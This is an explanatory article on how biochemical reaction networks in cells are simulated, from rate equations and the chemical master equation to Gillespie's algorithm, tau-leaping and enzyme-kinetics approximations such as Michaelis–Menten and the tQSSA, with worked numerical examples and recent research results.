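# Simulating biochemical reaction networks inside cells: the equations, the cost, and how much detail can be left out

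## Reaction networks and the equations used to simulate them

A biochemical reaction network is a set of molecular species and the reactions that turn some of them into others, each at its own rate. A species is one distinguishable kind of molecule, such as a sugar or an enzyme. A gene with a protein attached to it is a different species from the same gene with nothing attached. A cell's complete network has thousands of species, and its reactions copy genes, build proteins, break down food and pass signals from the cell's surface to its interior. Biologists simulate parts of this network to explain what cells do and to predict the effects of drugs and mutations.

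Anyone simulating a reaction network has to decide which molecules to count, whether their positions matter, and whether to keep the randomness of individual collisions. These decisions determine how much computation the model needs and the ways in which it can be wrong. They are a textbook exercise for a single enzyme, but nobody knows how much of the chemistry would have to be included in a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail.

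Cells are so small that counting molecules often makes more sense than measuring concentrations. The copy number of a species is the number of its molecules present in a cell or compartment. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a volume of about one femtolitre (10⁻¹⁵ litres), and a single molecule in that volume already amounts to a concentration of

$$\frac{1}{6.022\times10^{23}\ \text{mol}^{-1}\times10^{-15}\ \text{L}}\approx 1.7\times10^{-9}\ \text{mol/L},$$

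or 1.7 nanomolar (nM). Frazier, Chushak and Foy (2009), in *Stochastic simulation and analysis of biomolecular reaction networks*, work with a vesicle of half that volume, where 1 micromolar comes to 301 molecules. At that scale a gene may exist as a single copy, while a chemical at millimolar concentration runs to several hundred thousand. Larger cells have a wider spread. Solan and Getz (2025), in *An exact tau-leaping method*, put a human neuron at one or two copies of each gene and 500 billion potassium atoms.

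### From concentrations down to atoms

A network of two reactions, production and decay, is enough to show how the levels of description differ. Suppose a cell makes a protein, A, at a steady 10 molecules per second, and each molecule of A breaks down with a probability of 0.1 per second, so it lasts 10 seconds on average. Erban, Chapman and Maini (2007) use the same two reactions to teach the subject in *A practical guide to stochastic simulations of reaction-diffusion processes*.

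The coarsest description in common use is the rate equation. It rests on mass action, the rule that a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations. For A + B → C the rate is k[A][B], where the rate constant k measures how readily the two react. Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2016), in *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics*, trace the rule to Guldberg and Waage, who formulated it in the 1860s for macroscopic amounts of chemicals in solution. Adding up the contributions of all the reactions gives one ordinary differential equation per species:

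$$\frac{d\phi_i}{dt}=\sum_j \nu_{ij}\,k_j\prod_m \phi_m^{\,s_{mj}}$$

Here φᵢ is the concentration of species i, s_mj is the number of molecules of species m that reaction j takes in, and ν_ij is the net change in species i when reaction j happens once. In the example, with A as the number of molecules instead of the concentration, the equation is dA/dt = 10 − 0.1A, and A settles at 100 from any starting point. This kind of equation is valid if the contents are well mixed, so that position makes no difference, and if copy numbers are large enough for random fluctuations to average out.

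Including fluctuations requires working with probabilities. The propensity of a reaction is the probability per unit time that it happens, given the current copy numbers. *Modeling and Simulating Chemical Reactions* (Higham, 2008) lists the forms that follow from mass action. A reaction of one molecule of X has propensity cX, and a reaction between different species X and Y has propensity cXY. A reaction between two molecules of X has propensity cX(X − 1)/2, because there are X(X − 1)/2 distinct pairs. This last propensity is correctly zero when only one X is left, whereas a rate equation with an X² term would let the reaction continue. For reactions between pairs, the constant c also depends on the volume, since two given molecules meet less often in a larger space.

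The chemical Langevin equation adds a noise term for every reaction:

$$dX_i=\sum_j \nu_{ij}\,a_j(X)\,dt+\sum_j \nu_{ij}\sqrt{a_j(X)}\,dW_j$$

The first sum is the rate equation again, written with propensities aⱼ. In the second, each dWⱼ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance dt. The equation is a good approximation if some time step is long enough for every reaction to happen many times but short enough that the propensities barely change. One second is suitable in the example, because about 10 molecules appear, about 10 vanish, and a population of 100 shifts by four or five. No such step exists when there are only a handful of molecules. X is also a real number here, so it can take values with no physical meaning, such as 0.4 of a gene. Near zero, the noise can push X below zero, where the square root has no real value.

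The chemical master equation (CME) keeps the molecules whole. Its unknown is the probability P(x, t) of every possible combination x of copy numbers at time t. Higham derives it by looking at an interval dt so short that at most one reaction fits into it. The system can be in state x at the end of the interval in only two ways: either it was there already and nothing happened, or it was one reaction away and that reaction happened. Writing down both probabilities and letting dt shrink gives

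$$\frac{dP(x,t)}{dt}=\sum_j\big[a_j(x-\nu_j)\,P(x-\nu_j,t)-a_j(x)\,P(x,t)\big].$$

For the example, with pₙ the probability of having n copies of A, this becomes

$$\frac{dp_n}{dt}=10\,p_{n-1}+0.1\,(n+1)\,p_{n+1}-(10+0.1\,n)\,p_n .$$

The chemical master equation (CME) still assumes that the contents are well mixed, at constant volume and in thermal equilibrium. When those conditions hold, it is the standard for judging the coarser equations. Its drawback is size, because it has one equation for each possible state of the system, even when there are few species.

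All of these treat the cell as a stirred bag. The reaction-diffusion master equation (RDME) relaxes that by cutting the cell into small cubes, each with its own well-mixed contents. Diffusion then enters as one more kind of reaction: a molecule with diffusion constant D hops from its cube, of side h, into any given neighbour with propensity D/h². A cube has six neighbours, so for a molecule with a diffusion constant of 1 square micrometre per second on a 10-nanometre grid the total is

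$$\frac{6D}{h^2}=\frac{6\times 1\ \mu\text{m}^2/\text{s}}{(0.01\ \mu\text{m})^2}=60{,}000\ \text{jumps per second}.$$

One hundred molecules of A would make 6 million jumps a second, while only 20 reactions occurred. Making the cubes ten times wider would cut the number of jumps a hundredfold, but each cube has to be small enough to treat as well mixed. The cubes can't be too small either, because as they approach the size of the molecules, two reaction partners land in the same cube more and more rarely, and the simulated reaction becomes slower than the real one.

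Particle tracking replaces the grid with coordinates for every molecule. In a time step Δt, a molecule moves along each axis by √(2DΔt) times a random number from the standard normal distribution. In the simplest version, which goes back to the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, two partners react as soon as they come within a distance σ of each other, which corresponds to a bulk rate constant of 4π(D_A + D_B)σ. The model represents the surrounding water only through the random movements and ignores the shape and orientation of the molecules. Since σ is a few nanometres, the time steps have to be short. At D = 1 square micrometre per second, a molecule moves about 1.4 nanometres along each axis in a microsecond.

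At the lowest level, molecular dynamics solves Newton's equation, mᵢ d²rᵢ/dt² = −∂U/∂rᵢ, for every atom, including those in water. Here mᵢ and rᵢ are the mass and position of atom i, and U is an empirical formula for the energy of the whole arrangement. The usual energy formulas treat chemical bonds as permanent, so simulating a reaction also requires quantum chemistry. The time step is about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one second takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Higham rules the method out for large numbers of molecules or long times. The table below gives rough estimates of the computation needed to simulate one second of the example in a one-femtolitre cell.

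| Level | What the computer stores | Work for one second of cell time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate equation | one concentration | about 1 step |
| Langevin equation | one real-valued copy number | about 1 step |
| CME, sampled one reaction at a time | one whole number | about 20 reactions |
| RDME, 10 nm cubes | the contents of a million cubes | about 6 million jumps |
| Particle tracking, 1 µs steps | 100 positions | 100 million moves |
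| Molecular dynamics, 1 fs steps | about 10¹¹ atoms | about 10²⁶ atom moves |

A machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) would need three years for the last row if each atom move took one operation, and a real move takes far more.

For this network, the extra computation needed for a more detailed model would be wasted. Production and decay do not depend on where the molecules are, so the RDME and particle tracking give the same distribution of copy numbers as the CME, and the rate equation already gives the right mean. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed model with one that has fewer variables but keeps the behaviour of interest, and every step up the table is an example. It works when the missing detail is irrelevant to that behaviour. This can happen because some reactions are so much faster than the others that they can be treated as already settled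 (timescale separation), or because large-scale behaviour depends on the small scale only through a few summary quantities (scale separation). One such quantity is D, which summarises the effect of all the collisions between a protein and the water around it.

The list of reactions already leaves out some detail. Schnoerr and colleagues point out that modellers often write the copying of a gene into RNA as a single reaction, although an enzyme has to find the gene, bind to it and slide along its whole length.

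### Simulating one reaction at a time

Solving the CME directly is infeasible for most networks, so modellers sample from its solution instead. The stochastic simulation algorithm (SSA), which Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s, generates random histories of the copy numbers. *Rule-Based Gillespie Simulation of Chemical Systems* (2025) quotes Gillespie as saying that it does this "in exact accordance with the Chemical Master Equation".

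The algorithm depends on one fact about waiting times. Let a₀ be the sum of all the propensities. In each tiny interval dτ the probability that nothing has happened yet shrinks by a factor 1 − a₀dτ, and so after a time τ it is e^(−a₀τ). The wait for the next reaction therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a₀. A computer can draw such a wait from a single random number, and each cycle goes like this:

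1. Compute the propensity aⱼ of every reaction, and their sum a₀.
2. Draw a random number r₁ between 0 and 1 and set the wait to τ = ln(1/r₁)/a₀.
3. Draw a second random number r₂ and use it to pick one reaction, each with probability aⱼ/a₀.
4. Change the copy numbers accordingly, move the clock forward by τ, and go back to the start.

In the example with 100 molecules present, production has propensity 10 per second and decay has propensity 0.1 × 100 = 10 per second, so a₀ = 20 per second. If r₁ = 0.5, the wait is ln 2/20 = 0.035 seconds. If r₂ = 0.3, it falls in the interval for production, which runs from 0 to 10/20 = 0.5, so the count rises to 101. In the next cycle, decay has propensity 10.1 per second and a₀ is 20.1 per second. If r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.8, the wait is 0.005 seconds and a molecule decays, returning the count to 100.

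Erban and colleagues compare the SSA with the obvious alternative of advancing in small fixed steps and checking at each one whether a reaction happens. With 20 molecules that decay at 0.1 per second and steps of 0.005 seconds, the chance of a decay per step is at most 1%, so nearly all the random numbers are used on steps in which nothing happens. The fixed-step method is also approximate, whereas the SSA is exact and draws random numbers only for reactions that occur.

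A single run gives only one possible history, though, so reproducible numbers come from averaging many runs. These averages converge slowly. If copy numbers at a given moment have a standard deviation of 10, then 100 runs estimate the mean to within about ±1, and 10,000 runs estimate it to within about ±0.1.

### When rate equations mislead

At steady state, the copy number in this example follows a Poisson distribution, pₙ = e^(−λ)λⁿ/n!, whose mean λ is the production rate divided by the decay constant and whose standard deviation is √λ. With production at 10 per second, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The count lies between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, and the chance of finding no molecules is around 10⁻⁴³, so the rate equation's constant value of 100 is a fair summary.

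If production is cut to 0.1 per second, the mean falls to 1 and the spread is also 1. The rate equation predicts a constant single molecule. Under the CME, there are no molecules 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more the remaining 26%. If A is a protein that keeps a gene switched off, no A is present to do so more than a third of the time, and the rate equation does not show this.

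Erban and colleagues show that for simple decay, the average over stochastic runs equals the solution of the rate equation, but they warn that this is not true of reaction networks in general. The average speed of a reaction between two molecules depends on the average of the product of their copy numbers, whereas the rate equation uses the product of the averages. Suppose A and B are each present as a single copy half the time, but never at the same moment. The product of the averages is ¼, so the rate equation predicts that they react at a quarter of the rate constant, even though they never meet. The error is worst for a bistable switch, a network with two stable states under the same conditions. In a rate equation, the switch stays in whichever state it settles into first, while in a cell a run of chance events can flip it.

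Randomness has less effect as the number of molecules grows. In *Exactly simulating stochastic chemical reaction networks in sub-constant time per reaction*, Petrack and Doty (2025) simulated a predator-prey network, in which prey multiply, predators die, and a predator reproduces when it eats a prey. The random histories differ visibly from the solution of the rate equation at 1,000 molecules, but the curves are nearly indistinguishable at 100 million. In a small population, the prey can also die out by chance, followed by the predators, whereas the rate equation for this network gives cycles that never end.

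This randomness can be measured in living cells. In a 2002 experiment described by Schnoerr and colleagues, Michael Elowitz and colleagues gave *E. coli* two genes under identical control, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and one for a yellow. Differences in the cells' surroundings or general state should make both colours brighter or dimmer together, while chance in the chemistry should change each colour independently. Both contributed substantially to the variation between cells.

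### Leaps, and the trouble with fast reactions

If 20 reactions a second are too many to simulate singly, one can do them in bulk. Tau-leaping fixes the propensities at their current values for a time τ and draws the number of times each reaction fires from a Poisson distribution:

$$X(t+\tau)=X(t)+\sum_j \nu_j\,\mathrm{Poisson}\big(a_j(X(t))\,\tau\big)$$

In the example, a leap of one second requires drawing two Poisson random numbers, each with mean 10, and replaces about 20 cycles of the SSA. Higham uses the same formula to connect the levels of description. When every aⱼτ is large, each Poisson number can be approximated by a normal one with the same mean and variance, which gives the Langevin equation. Removing the noise from the Langevin equation gives the rate equation.

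Tau-leaping's error comes from holding the propensities constant during each leap. In an example from Solan and Getz, 48 atoms decay, and a single leap across the whole period happens to draw 55 decays, leaving −7 atoms. Shorter leaps make this less likely, and adaptive versions choose the leap length τ as they go so that the propensities change little. How many steps this saves depends on the network. Chen, Mao and Xiu (2026), in *Data-driven Effective Modeling of Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*, counted steps for several small systems. On the Brusselator, a model chemical oscillator with thousands of molecules, the SSA took 1.6 million steps and adaptive tau-leaping took 210,000. On a simple chain of conversions with fewer than 200 molecules, they took 190 and 180. Fixed-length leaps did worse and became unstable on a fast predator-prey network.

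Fast reactions cause much of this. A network is stiff if it contains reactions on widely different timescales, and Frazier and colleagues note that networks with gene expression usually are. Consider a protein that attaches to a gene and drops off again a thousand times a second, while the gene produces one RNA molecule every ten minutes. An SSA run has to simulate more than a million attachments and detachments for each RNA, so almost all the computing time goes to an equilibrium that was known in advance. Stiffness also affects rate equations. A simple solver has to keep its step below about twice the timescale of the fastest reaction, even long after that reaction has settled, or the numerical solution diverges. Implicit solvers, which find each new state by solving an equation for it, avoid this limit with a moderate amount of extra computation. For random simulation, the usual remedies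 are to eliminate the fast reactions from the model or to combine several methods in one simulation.

### Events, species and unknown rates

The scale of a cell creates three separate obstacles to simulating it, which are the number of reaction events, the number of species, and the number of rate constants that nobody has measured. Progress on one does little for the others, which matters when judging the faster solvers of 2025 and 2026.

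The computing time of the standard SSA grows in proportion to the number of events. More processors speed up the estimation of averages, because independent runs can go to separate machines, but Frazier and colleagues point out that a single run is hard to divide among processors. Vilar and Saiz (2026), in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation With Deep‐Learning‐Scale Gradient Optimization*, reach 1.9 billion exact reaction steps per second on a graphics processor by simulating many histories in parallel.

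Petrack and Doty speed up the single run. Their algorithm is the first exact one with a proof that its running time grows more slowly than the number of reactions, and it uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. If one picks molecules at random from a population of n, it takes about √n picks to get the same molecule twice. Until then the reactions cannot interfere with one another, so the program can process them as a batch and then handle the reaction involving the repeated molecule separately. This speeds up the simulation by a factor of up to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, but the benefit appears only in large populations. On the predator-prey network, the method was clearly faster than the fastest available SSA program from 10 million molecules upward. On the Oregonator, another model oscillator, the ordinary SSA stayed ahead at every size that could be simulated quickly.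 A whole *E. coli* cell has only a few million protein molecules, so the method is not yet much use for bacterial proteins.

Solan and Getz get a smaller gain on networks that are more like real biology. Their method, tau-splitting, makes a leap while computing how far each propensity could drift without changing the number of firings drawn. If the drift stays within those bounds, the leap is exact and the program keeps it. Otherwise, it halves the interval and tries again. For the 48 atoms, it rejects the leap to −7 and the half-length leap, then accepts a quarter-length leap with 35 decays. On a model of B-cell receptor signalling with 1,122 species and 24,280 reactions, the program ran 4.8 and 11.7 times faster than two earlier exact methods. On a smaller immune signalling network, it ran 2.0 and 4.5 times faster. These speedups would reduce a year of computing to between one and six months,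 which is useful but doesn't change which simulations are feasible.

Chen and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the SSA over a fixed time interval. They run the SSA in short bursts from up to 120,000 random starting points, then train the network to take a state and generate the state one interval later, with the right randomness. The Brusselator run that took the SSA 1.6 million steps takes 1,500 with the learned model, with an error of about 7% in the mean. On the Oregonator, the error in the mean was 44%, slightly worse than tau-leaping with the same step. All the test networks had two or three species. The comparison counts steps rather than running time, and one neural network step takes more computation than one SSA step. Each model is trained for a single set of rate constants, so changing a rate requires new training data.

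The full CME is especially hard to solve when there are many species, because L species that can each take M different copy numbers have M^L possible states. The established approach, finite state projection, discards improbable states and solves for the rest with a known bound on the error. It typically works for only a few species, according to *Interpretable Neural Approximation of Stochastic Reaction Dynamics with Guaranteed Reliability* (Badolle, Theuer and colleagues, 2025). Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, instead store the distribution in a neural network. The network gives the probability of each species' copy number conditional on the copy numbers of the species listed before it, and the product of these probabilities is the joint probability. At each time step, the program retrains the network to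 match the distribution that the CME gives for the next step. On a genetic switch, the method was 5 to 22 times faster than the group's previous version, and in simulations of a bistable reaction spread over eight sites, it covered 3 × 10¹⁵ states.

Weng and colleagues solved the CME for a signalling cascade of 16 species and 35 reactions, which they believe is the largest biochemical network for which anyone has done so. Copy numbers ranged only from 0 to 9, and the calculation took 127.6 hours on one graphics processor. The results matched SSA runs. The best reason to solve the CME instead of using the SSA is that the solution directly gives the probabilities of rare states, which an SSA run may almost never visit.

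Badolle and colleagues estimate averages, which are often all that a biologist needs. Their program trains a neural network to predict an average output for any starting state and time, then corrects the prediction with a small number of SSA runs. If the neural network has learned badly, the corrected estimate is noisier but still unbiased. That guarantee is rare among learned solvers and probably worth more than another tenfold speedup. They tested the program on nine reaction networks of up to ten species. Networks of ten or sixteen species are still far smaller than those in a cell.

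The SSA handles many species better because it never lists the states. The work per event still grows, since the program has to find the next reaction among more candidates and update more propensities afterwards, but good data structures keep that growth slow. A program can also generate reactions only when the molecules for them are present. *Rule-Based Gillespie Simulation of Chemical Systems* explains that this helps if a run uses only a small part of a large network at any time. Writing the network down is also laborious. Frazier and colleagues' model of two genes and the enzymes they encode was meant to be conceptually simple, but it had 249 variables and 287 reactions.

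Each of those reactions needs a rate constant, and no one has measured it for most reactions in most cells. Researchers instead estimate the constants by repeatedly running the simulation, comparing its output with data and adjusting the rates. Neural networks with billions of parameters are trained in this way because calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Calculus can't do this directly for the SSA, because a small change in a rate either leaves the choice of the next reaction unchanged or switches it abruptly to another, so there is no slope to follow. Vilar and Saiz report that the usual alternative, trying many sets of rates and keeping those whose output resembles the data, has been limited to fewer than a dozen parameters. Their method keeps the simulation exact and replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth blend of all the possible reactions only when computing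 the adjustment. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong but accurate enough to improve the fit.

With this they trained a gene network of 203,796 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy, and they fitted the opening and closing of two ion channels to laboratory recordings. The first result shows that the optimisation scales, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find the rates in a real cell. Any set of rates that sorts the digits is a success, and there are plenty of labelled digits to train on. A cell has one true set of rates, but the available measurements may be compatible with many others. If so, a faster optimiser will find one of these sets, with no way to tell whether it is the right one.

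## A single enzyme: leaving out the fast steps

Biochemists were eliminating fast reactions from their models long before anyone simulated a cell. The standard case is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The enzyme E binds its substrate S, the molecule it acts on, to form a complex C. The complex then either falls apart again or turns the substrate into a product P and releases it:

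$$E+S\;\underset{k_b}{\overset{k_f}{\rightleftharpoons}}\;C\;\xrightarrow{k_{cat}}\;E+P$$

Mass action gives the rates of change of the complex and the product:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k_f\,E\,S-(k_b+k_{cat})\,C,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=k_{cat}\,C$$

The total amount of enzyme, E₀ = E + C, never changes. If the complex forms and breaks up quickly compared with the rate at which substrate runs out, it soon reaches a level where gains match losses. Setting dC/dt to zero and writing E₀ − C for the free enzyme gives

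$$C=\frac{E_0S}{K_M+S},\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{k_{cat}E_0S}{K_M+S},\qquad K_M=\frac{k_b+k_{cat}}{k_f}.$$

The second formula is the Michaelis–Menten rate law. K_M is the concentration of free substrate at which half the enzyme is occupied. Three reactions have become one, S → P, and the modeller needs two constants instead of three.

The complex is only approximately at steady state, because its concentration must fall as the substrate runs out. *Dynamical aspects of the total QSSA in Enzyme Kinetics* (2017) criticises textbooks that treat dC/dt = 0 as exact. If dC/dt were exactly zero, ES/C would stay at K_M, but it instead approaches a value between k_b/k_f and K_M.

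### How much enzyme is too much

Lee Segel and Marshall Slemrod worked out when the law is accurate. Their condition is that

$$\frac{E_0}{S_0+K_M}\ll 1,$$

where S₀ is the initial substrate concentration. The ratio estimates how much substrate disappears into the complex before the complex has settled. Free substrate binds at a rate of at most k_f E₀S₀, and the complex takes a time of about 1/(k_f(S₀ + K_M)) to settle. Multiplying the two and dividing by S₀ gives the fraction lost.

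When S₀ = K_M = 10 micromolar, 0.1 micromolar of enzyme gives a ratio of 0.1/20 = 0.005, so only 0.5% of the substrate is bound in the complex and the Michaelis–Menten law holds. With 20 micromolar of enzyme, the ratio is 20/20 = 1 and the condition fails. The formula for C then gives 10 micromolar of complex, which would leave no free substrate. Accounting for the substrate lost to binding gives 5.9 micromolar of complex, so the law overestimates the initial rate of production by 71%. The same comparison with 0.1 micromolar of enzyme gives an error of 0.25%.

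Most metabolic enzymes are safely in the first case. Kim and Tyson (2020), in *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks*, put their concentrations at typically a thousandth of their substrates'. In signalling, however, the substrate is usually another protein, present in numbers similar to the enzyme's. One protein, a kinase, switches another on or off by attaching a phosphate group to it, and a third, a phosphatase, removes the phosphate. The condition for the law can still be met when the numbers are similar, since a large K_M can keep the ratio small, as *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* points out. But the same paper warns that the condition applies to one reaction in isolation and generally does not guarantee accuracy inside a network.

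A wrong rate law can also produce behaviour that the full mass-action model does not show. Kim and Tyson modelled a protein that a kinase phosphorylates and a phosphatase dephosphorylates. With Michaelis–Menten laws for both enzymes, the phosphorylated fraction jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the amount of kinase passes a threshold, however abundant the enzymes are. In the mass-action model, the change becomes gradual once there is as much enzyme as substrate. When they made the phosphorylated protein stimulate production of the kinase, the Michaelis–Menten version was bistable over a wide range of production rates, but the mass-action version had a single stable state throughout.

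Early models of the cell cycle by Tyson, Béla Novák and colleagues had this fault. Experiments later confirmed the switches that the models predicted, yet some of the models could not produce them once written out in mass-action steps. As Kim and Tyson describe, *Modeling Networks of Coupled Enzymatic Reactions Using the Total Quasi-Steady State Approximation* (Ciliberto, Capuani and Tyson, 2007) dealt with one such case, in which two kinases inactivate each other. The mass-action model is not bistable for any choice of rate constants, but it becomes bistable if one kinase keeps some activity after phosphorylation. The original prediction was correct, but the chemistry needed this extra assumption, which the rate law did not show.

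### Counting free and bound substrate together

The remedy keeps the assumption that the complex settles quickly and changes the quantity it has to outpace. Free substrate S falls whenever a molecule binds. Total substrate, Ŝ = S + C, is unaffected by binding and unbinding and falls only when the enzyme makes product, so it changes more slowly. Replacing S with Ŝ − C in the balance for the complex gives a quadratic equation, and its smaller root is the physical one:

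$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{k_{cat}}{2}\left[E_0+K_M+\hat S-\sqrt{(E_0+K_M+\hat S)^2-4E_0\hat S}\,\right]$$

This is the total quasi-steady-state approximation (tQSSA), which José Borghans, Rob de Boer and Segel introduced in 1996. It gives the 5.9 micromolar above. *The Quasi-Steady-State Approximations revisited* (2019) derives it with the product P as the slow variable, which is equivalent because Ŝ = S₀ − P.

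The tQSSA also has a validity condition, but it is mild. The quantity that must be small never exceeds k_cat/(4(k_b + k_cat)), which is always below ¼ and is tiny if the complex usually dissociates before the enzyme converts the substrate. In Kim and Tyson's simulations with the Segel–Slemrod ratio at 1, the tQSSA reproduced the accumulation of product, while the Michaelis–Menten curve was far off. Fitting the Michaelis–Menten law to the true curve also gave a badly wrong K_M. Such a fit can still look fine, which is a problem for anyone who takes rate constants from the literature.

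The tQSSA can also capture behaviour that the simpler law misses. In the daily clock of mammalian cells, a repressor protein shuts down its own production by binding tightly to an activator present in similar amounts. Kim and Tyson found no oscillations for any parameters with the Michaelis–Menten form for this binding, whereas the tQSSA and mass-action models both oscillate. The Michaelis–Menten form and the tQSSA both need binding to be fast. *Generalized Michaelis–Menten rate law with time-varying molecular concentrations* extends the tQSSA to cases where the amount of complex lags behind the changing concentrations.

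### Using a rate law as a propensity

The reduction can save even more computation in the SSA, which simulates each binding separately. If unbinding is nine times as fast as catalysis, each product takes 20 events on average, made up of ten bindings, nine unbindings and one catalysis. Modellers therefore often convert the Michaelis–Menten law from concentrations to copy numbers and use it as the propensity of a single reaction, S → P.

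Christopher Rao and Adam Arkin argued in 2003 that this is valid whenever the deterministic law is. Eilertsen and Stroberg (2026), in *Timescale disparity and the reduction of the chemical master equation*, trace how that view came apart. Kevin Sanft and colleagues noticed that the shortcut sometimes gave too much variance, and Philipp Thomas and colleagues then calculated the error. The variance that the reaction contributes should be smaller by a factor of 1 − η, where

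$$\eta=\frac{2\,(k_{cat}/k_f)\,S}{(S+K_M)^2}.$$

The correction is largest at S = K_M, where η = k_cat/(2(k_b + k_cat)). It is 5% when unbinding is nine times as fast as catalysis. It approaches 50% when unbinding is much slower than catalysis, even if there is so little enzyme that the deterministic law is nearly exact.

The reason is that a propensity implies exponentially distributed waits, but each product of a real enzyme requires two waits, one for a substrate molecule and one for catalysis. When the two waits are equally long on average, their sum has half the variance of a single exponential wait with the same mean, so products appear more regularly than the shortcut predicts. The first wait is negligible when substrate is abundant, and the second is negligible by comparison when substrate is scarce, so the shortcut is accurate at both extremes. It is also accurate when most complexes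 fall apart before catalysis, because a long series of failed attempts has nearly exponential timing.

Eilertsen and Stroberg looked for a general rule for when such shortcuts give the right mean and variance, and proved one for networks with two changing species in which every reaction starts from a single molecule. In the network X ⇌ Y → P, a reduced CME for X is accurate if the step from X to Y is the slow one. If the step from Y to P is slow, molecules switch between X and Y many times before becoming P. With 100 molecules at the start and equal rates in both directions, the number of X molecules soon fluctuates around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A reduced model in which X only decays has none of these fluctuations at the start. But a reduced model for P works well, because switching between X and Y does not change the number of P molecules.

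Their criterion is that the species being counted must change one-for-one with the slow variable, the combination of amounts that the fast reactions do not change. For an enzyme, the relation between substrate and slow variable is nearly linear at very low and very high substrate concentrations and curved near K_M, which is where the variance is wrong. This explains the failure, but no theorem yet covers networks in which molecules react in pairs.

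### Small numbers and tight binding

Total substrate is a slower variable than free substrate, so the tQSSA is also a natural choice for random simulation. An exact reduction would need the average number of complexes for each possible total, but this average is rarely available. *Stochastic Total Quasi-Steady-State Approximation for the Michaelis-Menten Scheme* (2015) describes the usual substitute, the deterministic value. The substitute worked very well in Kim and Tyson's tests. The time to convert all the substrate of a small reaction was 3.24 ± 1.40 in the full simulation and 3.22 ± 1.37 in the reduced one.

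*Asymptotic Analysis of the Total Quasi-Steady State Approximation* (Ganguly and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) rigorously derives the tQSSA from the random model as a law of large numbers and describes the fluctuations around it with a central limit theorem. Both results hold in a limit, so they don't establish how accurate the approximation is with ten molecules.

The stochastic tQSSA can be inaccurate. *Validity of the total quasi-steady-state approximation in stochastic biochemical reaction networks* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2025) shows this with a model of gene regulation. Ten copies of a gene share ten molecules of a repressor, which blocks the copying of the gene into RNA while attached. A free repressor and a free gene bind at a rate of 100 per second, and a bound pair separates about once a second. The tQSSA gives an average of 0.31 free genes, but solving the CME for the binding gives 0.095, so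 the reduced model produces more than three times as much RNA as it should. The deterministic tQSSA still agrees with the full deterministic model at the same rates.

The error comes from multiplying averages, which also makes ordinary rate equations fail for small numbers of molecules. Whenever a pair separates, it leaves one free gene and one free repressor, which quickly bind again. The tQSSA treats the two as independent and so underestimates how often they bind.

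According to Song and colleagues, leaving out the fast steps is risky when the two partners have similar copy numbers and the copy number times the dissociation constant (in molecules per cell) is below 10. The dissociation constant is k_b/k_f, and a low value means tight binding. In a one-femtolitre cell with 10 copies of each partner, the threshold is a dissociation constant of about 1.7 nanomolar. With 1,000 copies of each, it drops to 17 picomolar, so the problem mostly affects genes and rare proteins.

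Dividing the cell into compartments makes the problem more likely. In a second test, the reduced model again produced too much RNA, even though there were 31 repressors and only two genes. The repressors were spread over 31 compartments, and both genes were in the middle one, with about one repressor. Song and colleagues recommend checking the condition in each compartment and switching to another formula, the low-state approximation, wherever binding is tight.

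### The budding yeast cell cycle

Errors of this kind are harder to trace in a model of a whole cellular process. Budding yeast cells, for example, vary widely in how long they take to divide. The length of the first phase of the cycle, before a bud appears, has a standard deviation of about half its mean. Most models of the cycle are rate equations that use Michaelis–Menten laws and other simplified formulas. They reproduce the sharp switches between phases but not the variation between cells.

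*A hybrid stochastic model of the budding yeast cell cycle* (Ahmadian, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reviews attempts to add randomness to cell-cycle models. The simplest was to use every compressed rate law directly as a propensity. David Ball and colleagues found that this reproduced the variability they measured in real cells only with unrealistic parameters. Sandip Kar and colleagues instead unpacked the Michaelis–Menten laws of a three-variable model into elementary steps, which produced a model with 19 species and 47 reactions. The larger model matched the measured noise for several features of the cycle, but Ahmadian and colleagues judged the approach infeasible for models with many more genes.

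A hybrid method avoids the unpacking by running the SSA only for gene expression, where a cell may contain only a few copies of each messenger RNA (mRNA, the working copy of a gene), and keeping rate equations for the proteins. On the three-variable model, it reproduced the noise levels of the unpacked version. This suggests that most of the variability comes from the mRNA, and that the simplest approach lacked noise more because it left out gene expression than because of how it modeled the enzymes.

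Ahmadian and colleagues extended the hybrid model to 45 proteins and 19 mRNAs. Simulated mother cells divided after 87 minutes on average, as in experiments, and daughters after 111 minutes, compared with a measured 112. The model also matched the behaviour of most of the mutant strains tested. But its division times varied too much. For mother cells, the standard deviation was 26% of the mean, compared with 14% in real cells.

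### The timing of fluctuations

A reduced model can have the right mean and variance and still misrepresent how two molecules fluctuate together. Marmolejo Lozano, Popović and Grima (2025), in *Effects of Model Reduction on Coherence and Information Transfer*, measured this with the coherence ξ(ω), the squared correlation between two fluctuating signals at frequency ω. It runs from 0 to 1 and determines how many bits per unit time the history of one molecule carries about the other, at least if the fluctuations are Gaussian:

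$$M=-\frac{1}{4\pi\ln 2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\ln\big(1-\xi(\omega)\big)\,d\omega$$

The test case was an enzyme with a steady supply of substrate, whose enzyme–substrate complex settled more than twenty times faster than anything else. A rigorously derived reduced model matched the full model's variances of substrate and product to within 0.2%. But the information rate between substrate and product was 1.83 bits per unit time in the full model and infinite in the reduced one. In the reduced reaction S → P, a substrate molecule disappears at the same instant as a product molecule appears, so the two signals stay correlated at arbitrarily high frequencies, and the integral over frequency that gives the information rate diverges. In the full model, the substrate first forms the complex, and the random delay before the product appears destroys the correlation at high frequencies.

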